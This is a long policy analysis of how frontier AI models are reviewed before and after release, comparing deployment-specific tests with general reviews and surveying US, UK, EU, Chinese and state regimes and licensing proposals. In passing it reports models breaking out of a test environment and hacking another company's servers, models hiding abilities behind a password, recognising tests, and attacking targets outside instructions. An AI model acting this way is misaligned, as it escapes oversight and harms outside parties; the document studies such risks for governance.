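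The researchers' minimum for working without a clinician was to classify at least 80% of both the hazardous and the harmless messages correctly. No tool or combination met it, and the best-balanced single tool classified 59% of each correctly. More sensitive alerts caught more hazards but gave clinicians more to read. One arrangement caught 85.5% of the hazards by flagging 729 of every 1,000 messages. A clinician who read the same number of messages chosen at random would catch about 73%, so the gain was modest for the amount of reading required.

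Narayanan and Kapoor treated bad medical advice as outside the scope of their argument, and thought studying models made sense for such harms. The clinical evidence suggests that their emphasis on context applies to medical advice too. Reviewers can measure how often a model gives bad advice, but the effect on patients also depends on what people tell the model and what they do with its answer.

### Application conditions for AI

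Reviewers could pass their findings to deployers as application conditions, as railway engineers do. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for machines such as self-driving vehicles and drones. Each AI component would come with a written contract listing the assumptions the component depends on and the properties its output should have. If an assumption fails, for example because a camera is too dirty, the component should report that its result is uncertain. The contract records what engineers expect but does not guarantee it, so they still have to test.

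For Model M, some of the conditions might look like this.

| Condition | Reason | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use only the versions listed in the review | The findings apply to those versions | The developer, or anyone who has the file and its hash |
| Repeat the honesty and refusal tests after fine-tuning | Training on a narrow subject can change behaviour elsewhere | The company that fine-tuned the model, and its customers |
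| Require human approval before the agent contacts outside systems | Models have attacked targets outside their instructions during long tasks | The company that runs the agent, and its auditors |
| Measure errors on local cases before use | Scripted cases differ from real ones | The hospital and the medical regulator |
| Do not use another copy of Model M as the only monitor | Two copies may make the same mistake | The builder of the system, and an outside assessor |

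The last condition comes from a standard concern in safety engineering. If two components share a design, one fault can disable both. McDermid and colleagues warn that the same could happen to two different models trained on the same data.

Someone has to enforce conditions on how a model is used. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can suspend a customer, restrict fine-tuning or withdraw an old version. It can't easily see whether a nurse in a hospital reads every alert. Laws can require developers to inform deployers, but someone still has to visit the hospital to check how staff use the model.

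McDermid and colleagues would give that job to the regulators of each sector. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency, for instance, could examine a voyage-planning tool built on a frontier model, but it has neither the legal power nor the staff to consider risks outside shipping. A national AI regulator would advise the sector regulators and deal with dangers that affect many sectors at once, such as the failure of booking systems for every kind of transport.

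This division leaves gaps when no sector regulator takes responsibility for a product. Kenya's medical device regulator decided that the system in the clinic trial fell outside its remit. The trial had its own ethics committees and safety board, but an ordinary clinic that bought the same tool would have neither.

Conditions are much harder to enforce on models with downloadable weights. To enforce a condition, someone has to know who is using the model, see what they are doing and be able to stop them. The developer loses all three abilities when it publishes the weights. No regulator can apply a condition to every copy, but a medical regulator can still inspect a hospital that runs one, because the hospital is a known institution that could lose its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor it for misuse and report what they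 find. This rule would cover cloud companies, but not a criminal with a private computer.

The remaining protection must come from the weights or from defences outside the model, such as email filters and patched software. The data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* is the best example of protection that survives fine-tuning by a determined attacker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a finer-grained method that removes individual tokens from the training text, and it became more effective at larger scale.

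Moonshot, a Chinese developer, has tried filtering to limit the hacking ability of a new Kimi model whose weights it plans to release. In the discussion under *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, one participant found the results on the company's private benchmarks "pretty weak". This fits the earlier reasons to expect filtering to work less well against hacking than against biological weapons. Safety depends much more on the model itself when the model is downloadable than when it is hosted, and developers know how to make the model itself safe against only a few dangers.

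### Model M in its four deployments

Suppose the general review of Model M produced four main findings. With the filters off, the model completed 18 of 50 simulated network attacks. None of 500 jailbreaks worked on the chat app with all its safeguards on. The model behaved well in 300 tests of conduct. It assigned the right urgency to 95% of a set of written medical cases.

| Finding | Chat app | Coding agent | Triage tool | Downloaded weights |
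|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 50 attacks completed | Carries over | Needs a new test with the agent's scaffold | Carries over | Carries over as a minimum |
| No successful jailbreaks | Carries over | Needs a new test | Void unless the tool has the same safeguards | Void |
| Good conduct in 300 tests | Carries over for similar situations | Needs a new test | Void after fine-tuning | Void after fine-tuning |
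| 95% on written medical cases | Needs a new test with ordinary users | Irrelevant | Needs a new test with real patients | Needs a new test for each medical use |

The chat app is the closest match to what the reviewers examined, so most of their findings carry over. The remaining uncertainty comes mainly from its large number of users. If the model misbehaved in 0.1% of conversations, it would still have a 74% chance of passing all 300 conduct tests. With a million conversations a day, that rate would mean about 1,000 incidents a day. The developer therefore has to monitor the app after release, and should test the app's advice on profiles of vulnerable people as well as on generic users.

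For the coding agent, the reviewers' result on network attacks is only a starting point, as the agent's new scaffold in May showed. The agent also reads files and web pages, where an attacker can hide instructions, but all 500 jailbreaks came through the chat window. The developer should test the agent in copies of its customers' working environments, on tasks that last for hours. Questions about hypothetical situations are a poor substitute, as AISI's replay with Mythos 5 showed.

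Very little of the general review still applies to the triage tool, apart from the findings on ability. Once the company that sells the tool has repeated the tests of honesty and refusals, the hospital can run it silently and compare its rankings with the nurses' decisions and with what later happened to the patients. To show with 95% confidence that the tool misses fewer than 1% of urgent cases, the hospital would need about 300 urgent patients in a row without a miss. If 8% of arrivals are urgent, the trial would have to include about 3,750 patients in total.

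Even a perfect silent trial would not show how nurses respond to the tool. They might copy its mistakes, as some of the Kenyan clinicians did, or ignore its good advice. The hospital should therefore start with a few shifts in which nurses see the rankings and a senior colleague reviews their decisions. If the developer replaces the underlying model during this period, the hospital will have to repeat at least part of the work.

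For the downloaded weights, only the finding on network attacks remains useful, and it is only a minimum. The other findings no longer apply, and no later test can replace them because there is no single deployment to test. The developer therefore has to rely on the general review alone when deciding whether to publish the weights.

### The two kinds of review side by side

A general review is also faster than a test of a deployed system. The Kenyan trial finished enrolling patients in July 2025, and its results appeared in June 2026. By then several generations of models had followed GPT-4o, and the researchers describe their findings as a record of one moment. Reviewers can repeat a laboratory test on a new model within days, so they can keep up with new versions much more easily. But a hospital cannot learn from a laboratory test how its own staff will use the tool.

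| | General review | Deployment-specific evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Mainly harms that depend on ability, such as attacks using newly found software flaws | Mainly harms that depend on users, tools and procedures, such as an overlooked emergency |
| Timing | Before release and after important changes to the model | Before use in each setting, then throughout use |
| Cost | High for thorough expert testing, but many deployers can share the results | Ranges from cheap local tests to trials with thousands of people, and each deployer pays again |
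| Repeatability | Good while the weights and test conditions stay the same | Limited, because users, staff and software keep changing |
| Access | The model with reduced safeguards, and ideally its weights and training records | The complete system, real cases, usage logs and information about outcomes |
| Blind spots | Real users, unfamiliar tools, combinations with other models, and conduct that tests do not bring out | Abilities that the setting does not use, misuse elsewhere, and harms too rare to appear in a trial |

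## Who reviews models before release, and with what powers

Laboratory tests on a new model can take only days, so officials have time to run them between training and release. Some governments now run these tests, and others require developers to report their own results. As of December 2026, most of the officials involved cannot block a release. China is the main exception, and its tests mostly cover the content of chatbots' answers.

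### Testing agreements in the United States

The main civilian testing office in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with five developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements since 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new ones in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

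By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow tests in classified facilities. CAISI concentrates on hacking and biological and chemical weapons.

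The public learns little from these tests. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that by November the office had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It had also been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The office receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political appointees could soften the findings, while others think the connection might bring the office more money.

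The lack of published findings is a serious weakness, whoever the staff report to. The developer can act on the results, but no one else who builds on or uses the model can, because they can't find out which version the office tested, what it found, or under what conditions the findings hold.

The office can't block a model either. In May it still had no permanent basis in law, and its agreements are voluntary. Its methods also have gaps. Sayash Kapoor, who argued in 2024 that safety is not a property of a model, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. A tester who checks only whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a serious mistake the agent made while booking it.

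### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order creating a second testing route, this one led by the security agencies. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), describes a four-part process.

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
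2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government work together to choose those partners.

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before the release to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Mondaq (2026) reports that earlier drafts allowed 90 days. Thirty days is enough for many hacking tests, since GPT-6 Astra typically needed less than two days for a run on the Zero Energy benchmark, but it is much less suitable for finding conduct that emerges only over months of ordinary work. The benchmark also doesn't cover biological weapons or misaligned conduct.

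One section of the order states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only what agencies can do under that section. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and agencies keep whatever powers they have under other laws.

The NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that outsiders cannot catch errors, and recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors. Britain's nuclear regulator also writes the standards it applies, but it publishes them and its conclusions so that others can challenge its reasoning. Outsiders cannot challenge a classified benchmark in this way. There is good reason to keep the test tasks secret, since developers could otherwise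 train models on them, but this applies much less to the threshold or the rules for choosing trusted partners.

The administration finished the detailed framework in early August, according to an official who confirmed this to CBS News without describing the contents (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Constantin reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) that the White House would not disclose who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The administration had still not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

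It is also hard to tell which companies take part. In late August, the NSA's deputy director did not name them, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). But when Google released Gemini 4 Argon to a vetted group of cybersecurity experts at the end of September, it announced that it was voluntarily giving the government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*.

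Mondaq suggests that developers may in practice find it hard to refuse to take part, because refusing could damage their reputation and attract national security scrutiny. Ten days after the order, the government showed that its powers went well beyond scrutiny.

### The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public earlier that week. In response to the order, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. National Law Review's *Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model on national security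 grounds.

Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a jailbreak of the safeguard that stops Fable 5 from finding software flaws. The company complained that it had received only verbal evidence of "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It did not think such a finding justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. It had worked with the government on safety before the release, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

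On 30 June, the department lifted the restrictions in a letter telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export the models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter. Anthropic had restored worldwide access to Fable 5 by the next day, as Bove reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026).

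The American government can therefore take a frontier model off the market, but to do so it used a power that Congress had not designed for reviewing models. Aircraft manufacturers know which standards their design must meet years before a decision, and British reactor companies can read the regulator's reasons. Anthropic had no published standard to meet and, by its own account, received no detailed written explanation.

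The scope of the order is also puzzling. The flaw was in Fable 5's filters, and Mythos 5 has no such filters, so the jailbreak would have given its vetted users little that they did not already have. The government may have had undisclosed reasons, but from what is public, it appears to have treated a finding about one system as a finding about the weights that both systems share.

Export controls would also be a poor tool for Model M, because the government can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

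### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, as Mascellino reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the Department of Commerce, did not sign.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. An independent board committee receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

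The Accord originally had no dates. The White House announced some after a meeting on 3 December, and Stan set them out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on its compliance, in the wording quoted by CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

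The auditors have no deadline, and companies do not have to wait for them before releasing a model. The Accord does not prescribe a test method or provide for a government-appointed auditor, so six auditors could use six different standards. The Associated Press reports that the administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

The audits will mainly examine the developer rather than a particular model. Evidence about the developer is still useful, and the outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case asked for more of it. But finding the developer's controls in good order doesn't show that the next model is safe, because a developer with good controls can still design a model badly.

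*Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) compares the Accord with the voluntary commitments that many of the same companies made to President Biden in 2023. The Accord goes further in one respect, because the companies agreed to include in their development process outside experts who can raise the alarm. If the experts have real access, they could see problems months before a release. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 commitments, told Sanger that officials recognised at the time that pledges alone would not be enough.

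### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers' consent, because it has no legal power to demand a model, set conditions or delay a release. It has more money than its American counterpart and publishes much more, including the results from Zero Energy and the replay of its own July incident. Companies and regulators that had no part in the tests can therefore learn from them, although AISI does not certify any model as safe.

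This access can also depend on the US government. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. An unnamed official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before sharing them with partners. A British official confirmed the request, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

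The request fits the logic of the June order. If a model can find flaws in government networks, officials want time to repair them before anyone else has the model. But the request also delayed the start of testing by a team with long experience of testing these models.

AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic did not provide Mythos 5.1, which it described as available only to certain American organisations. Kelly reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AISI did include Mythos 5.1 in the hacking scenarios it published in October, but it had lost the chance to report problems before customers had the model.

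The administration then withdrew the request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October described in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November, before Anthropic released it, which is consistent with that report. Britain has regained access but could lose it again without any change in British policy.

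### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for the AI systems that contain them. The developer's duties for the model apply regardless of how customers use it, while the duties for a system depend on its purpose. This resembles the distinction between a general review and a deployment-specific evaluation.

Model M's triage tool, for instance, would be a high-risk system, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage. The tool's maker would have to manage its risks, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. These duties take effect later than the duties for models.

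Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to prepare technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Model M's training takes 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is 12 times that threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the training run would cross the threshold, which it could calculate from the plan. It would also have to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

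The Act leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. A developer that follows the Code's safety chapter gives the Commission's AI Office a report on each new model's risks by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office accepts that the developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 working days later. A model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs less outside scrutiny. Developers that have not signed the Code must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

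The developer does not need approval, or even a reply, from the AI Office before launching the model. Officials may read the report for the first time when customers are already using the model.

The Commission has much stronger powers once it has a reason to act, and it has been able to enforce the rules on models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents from the developer. If these are not enough to establish whether the developer complies, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code. It can then ask the developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

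On paper, this is the most complete set of powers outside China. It includes published duties, a defined threshold, access for testers and the power to withdraw a model from the market. Its main weakness as a pre-release review is that officials rely on the developer's own report unless they have grounds to look further. If a model fails in a way its developer did not foresee, it would probably reach customers before officials found the problem.

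Developers must also tell companies that build systems on their models about each model's abilities and limits, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the kinds of data it was trained on. Under the Code, a developer normally has to answer a request for more information within 14 days. These companies need the same facts to write application conditions, but the arrangement is looser than the one for railway signals. The maker of the triage tool would have to show that its own system met the high-risk rules, but not how it had met or passed on the condition attached to each of the developer's findings.

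### China

China reviews generative AI services before they open to the public. Under interim measures that took effect in August 2023, the provider of any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, this covers most public chatbots. The provider applies through the administration's provincial office, which can test the service before passing the application to the national office. Successful services appear on a public list.

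A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks the provider has to test for, in five groups: violations of "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing, violations of personal rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive uses such as medicine. A national standard based on it took effect in November 2025.

- Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
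- The provider prepares at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks. In a random sample of at least 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
- The service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse, and at most 5% of a sample that it should answer.

The third test prevents a service from passing by refusing everything. But the pass marks suit offensive or inaccurate text much better than catastrophic misuse. A service could give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 questions and still pass the second test, a standard that would be far too low if those answers were working instructions for a biological weapon.

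Under the 2024 standard, providers should pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help make malware and biological weapons, but the standard sets no tests for these dangers. A service could therefore pass every numerical test without anyone measuring the abilities that matter most in American and British reviews.

The review covers a service with its filters in place, so the result provides little information about the weights alone. The measures also exclude companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China.

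China reuses its assessments much as the railway standard allows. A company that builds an app on an already assessed model can usually complete a simpler registration with its provincial office. This saves work, but an app can introduce problems that the original tests did not cover, for example if it is meant for sick people.

### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models that take more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, when they use outside evaluators, how they secure model weights and how they manage risks from internal use.

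The transparency report for each new frontier model describes the model's intended uses and restrictions. Larger developers must also state what role any outside evaluators played in their risk assessments. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days. If there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

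No California official tests the model or approves the report. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a violation, such as a large developer failing to follow its own framework. This gives developers a reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to promise less in them, since a vague framework carries less legal risk than one that commits to specific tests.

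New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It also relies on published frameworks and transparency reports, and gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill the legislature originally passed would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

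The state laws are most useful to outside reviewers as a source of evidence. METR or a university team can compare a company's framework with its reports and ask why a promised test is missing, but they can't check results the company has left out.

### Models in use before release

Most of these reviews begin because a developer is about to give a model to people outside the company. Developers often use a model themselves long before that, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

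Internal use can also cause harm outside the company. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a sealed test environment during a hacking evaluation. They then hacked into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face, according to Arab News. A review at the time of release would have come too late to prevent this.

Suppose Model M's developer finishes training on 1 March. On 15 March its engineers start using the coding agent on the company's own systems. The developer plans to give the model to trusted partners on 1 August and to the public on 1 September.

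- Under the American executive order, the government's access would start on 2 July at the earliest, if the developer takes part. By then the agent would have been at work inside the company for 109 days.
- The European Commission would already know that the model existed, because the developer had to notify it about the training run. But it would normally receive the risk report only when the model went on the European market.
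- In California the transparency report would be due on 1 August, because the trusted partners are third parties. The state would get a summary of the internal risks earlier, probably by June, if the developer reported every three months.
- Chinese officials would have no reason to examine the model until someone wanted to offer it to the public in mainland China.
- AISI could test the model in March, but only if the developer invited it.

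Nobody outside the company would have to test the model during those first 109 days. The engineers might have given it access to source code, to the computers that run experiments and to the training of the next model. They might also be using a version with fewer safeguards than the public version will have. Under these conditions, misaligned conduct could do the most damage, and a thief would gain the most from stealing the weights.

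Some rules do apply during this period. European signatories commit to lighter tests at points they choose during development, and must report serious incidents such as the theft of weights. The AI Act can also apply to a model before its separate release if the developer builds it into a product. One of the Act's recitals makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes code for a commercial product might fall outside that exception, though lawyers could argue either way.

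Three US federal agencies published ten voluntary practices on 16 October 2026 for organisations that train or evaluate agents. The practices include a structured risk assessment before each training run, evaluation or deployment, and ways to cut off an agent quickly. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that the agencies also define a new kind of incident, in which an agent takes significant actions without instructions and breaches its operator's limits. A shared definition would make companies' reports easier to compare, but under the practices the developer's own managers still decide whether to continue.

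Public release is a practical point to begin a review because it has a clear date and sharply increases the number of people who can misuse the model or suffer from its mistakes. Internal use usually starts gradually, when a few researchers try an unfinished checkpoint. Requiring an outside review of every checkpoint would greatly slow development, and reviewers would spend most of their time on checkpoints that had already been replaced. But at some point a developer decides to let a model act on important systems with little supervision, as Anthropic did when it ran a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview. That decision is specific enough to trigger an outside review, but none of these regimes requires one then.

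### The regimes in December 2026

| Regime | What reviewers examine | When | Access | Result | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US testing agreements | Hacking, biological and chemical abilities | Before and after release | Often versions with reduced safeguards | Feedback to developers and government; public reports have stopped | None |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Voluntary, on terms unpublished as of September | Classified assessment | None |
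| White House Accord | The developer's controls and monitoring | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026, with no date for results | Left to each company and its auditor | Reports to a board committee | None for the government |
| US export controls | Whatever officials consider a security risk | At any time; after release in the 2026 case | No routine access | Order to the developer | Can cut off foreign nationals |
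| Britain's AISI | Abilities, conduct and safeguards | Often before release | Voluntary, sometimes without safeguards | Advice to developers and published findings | None |
| EU AI Act and Code | The developer's risk report, and the model itself if officials investigate | Report normally due by market launch | Documents, then the model and source code if needed | Report to the AI Office; no certificate | No prior approval, but can restrict, withdraw or recall |
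| China's filing system | A public service, mainly the content of its answers | Before public launch | The working service and the provider's own assessment | Entry on a public list | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The developer's framework and reports | By deployment to third parties, with regular summaries of internal risks | Documents only | Published reports and confidential summaries | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | The developer's framework and reports | From 1 January 2027 | Documents only | Published reports and incident reports | None |

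## Proposals to make approval compulsory, and objections to them

Executive Order 14409 does not authorise licensing, so American officials would need a new law before they could routinely block a model's release. Researchers, campaigners and some leading developers have proposed what such a law should contain. They disagree about whether officials should judge a design, a trained model or a company, and whether officials should be able to block a release at all.

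### A licensing scheme based on aircraft certification

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out the most detailed scheme. It adapts aircraft type certification to frontier models and puts a hypothetical Federal AI Administration in charge. The developer would have to pass a gate at the end of each phase, from the first plans to the public launch.

1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use for training. A model above 10<sup>26</sup> operations enters the process, and the agency can also bring in a smaller one with an unusual design. Model M, at 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>, would need approval.
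2. Before training, the developer applies for a training authorisation. The application covers the architecture, the data, the planned deployment, the schedule, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict the model's scores at several checkpoints, with a margin of error for each. A board of officials and independent experts examines the application.
3. During training, the developer tests each checkpoint against its prediction. If a score falls outside the margin, the developer has to revise its later predictions and may have to tighten security. The board can halt training, for instance if the model matches the best existing ones when it is only a third of the way through.
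4. While the model trains, the agency and the developer write the certification basis, a list of everything the model must satisfy before release. The agency leads on this list, and the developer leads on a matching plan of experiments.
5. After training, the developer runs the experiments. The agency gets full access to the model, repeats a sample of the experiments without announcing which, and can add private tests.
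6. If the board is satisfied, the agency issues a deployment card that states where and how the developer may deploy the model. Any other deployment is illegal.
7. After release, the agency and the developer retest the model with the latest scaffolds. The developer reports incidents, tells the agency about further safety training and admits inspectors. The agency can fine the developer or withdraw the certificate.

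Forecasts made before training can be badly wrong, but the checkpoints would expose the errors early. Suppose Model M's developer predicts that the model will complete 5 to 10 of the 50 simulated attacks halfway through training, and it completes 16. The board can't yet tell whether the finished model will pass the danger limit of 30, but it has learned of the error in time to act. The developer also has a reason to predict accurately, because overestimating the model's ability means paying for security it doesn't need, and underestimating it risks a pause.

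The certification basis is the hardest document to write. In aviation, engineers can measure whether a twin-engined airliner 400 feet above the take-off surface can climb at the required minimum gradient of 1.2%. *Certified Safe* asks for AI requirements that are just as specific and testable, but does not list them. It does suggest how the agency could add special conditions. For example, if a checkpoint shows that a model can browse the web by itself, the agency could require the model to follow the files on websites that list which pages automated programs should avoid.

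The scheme certifies a model only for named kinds of deployment. Model M's developer might get permission to run the chat app and sell the coding agent, but not to publish the weights, because nobody could recall them. If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower deployment in which the requirement doesn't apply.

### Five problems the scheme leaves open

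*Certified Safe* grades the difficulties it expects and calls five of them "deep", meaning that compulsory approval will not work without much more research.

- A developer could deploy a different model from the one the agency approved, or secretly use an unapproved one inside the company. Researchers have shown that a model can hide its abilities until someone enters a password. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions only in laboratory tests, and regulators first heard the explanation from an employee who defied instructions.
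- The list of requirements might leave out an important danger. Two harmless-looking faults might also combine in a way that no single requirement covers.
- The experiments might not show that a model meets a requirement, even if the requirement is the right one.
- The threshold for computing power will become outdated. By one estimate, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match Model M two years later with 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, far below the threshold. Computing power also gets cheaper, so more and more companies could cross the threshold with models that are no longer at the frontier. The agency would have reasons to lower the threshold and to raise it.
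- The process might delay American developers so much that they lose their lead over foreign ones.

Some of these problems have grown since 2024. The scheme assumes that developers release a new generation every one or two years and that the agency will rarely have many applications at once. But developers now release models much more often. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes it harder to design experiments that prove good conduct.

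### The proposals of 2026

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models before their public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, would examine a model's abilities, its safeguards and the risks of the system the company plans to deploy. The requirement would take effect only when CAISI had enough experts and equipment. CAISI could recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would also have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

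Khan (2026) examined the proposal clause by clause for the Institute for Security and Technology, in a paper also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Khan concludes that an evaluator without the power to refuse is in effect a well-funded government testing team with a disclosure rule. The deadline weakens the evaluation further, because it is least effective when CAISI is busiest. Khan suggests a limited extension of the deadline instead of automatic permission when it passes.

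American drug law offers a precedent. *Certified Safe* recounts that a 1938 act gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only 60 days to reject an unsafe drug. Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

In August, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed supervising developers more closely. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework that meets federal minimum standards. Officials would test its models and inspect its practices, much as Federal Reserve staff permanently supervise the largest American banks. ARI wants both tests and inspections because each can reveal what the other misses. Tests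 can show that a model crossed a danger threshold and the company did nothing, while an inspection can show that the company skipped the tests.

ARI's plan would not require a licence for each release. Each company would have to set out in its framework when it will stop, and officials could also issue an emergency order to halt training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The export-control order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted from 12 to 30 June. Under ARI's rules, the government would have had to ask a court for an extension by 15 June.

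Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants officials to have the power to refuse approval. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory tests of risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises the outline's five principles.

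- Frontier companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company waits 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop the next one, except for safety work.
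- An agency sets capability thresholds, and a company can't train or deploy a model beyond them unless its safety measures have improved to match.

This plan would cover the period of internal use that most existing rules miss. Model M's developer would have to assess the risks by the time its engineers started using the coding agent, and a regulator could forbid that use. But the outline gives no values for the thresholds, so nobody can yet tell which models the plan would stop.

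Some critics want more than this. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Texas Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

| Proposal | Design before training | Trained model | Company | Power to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
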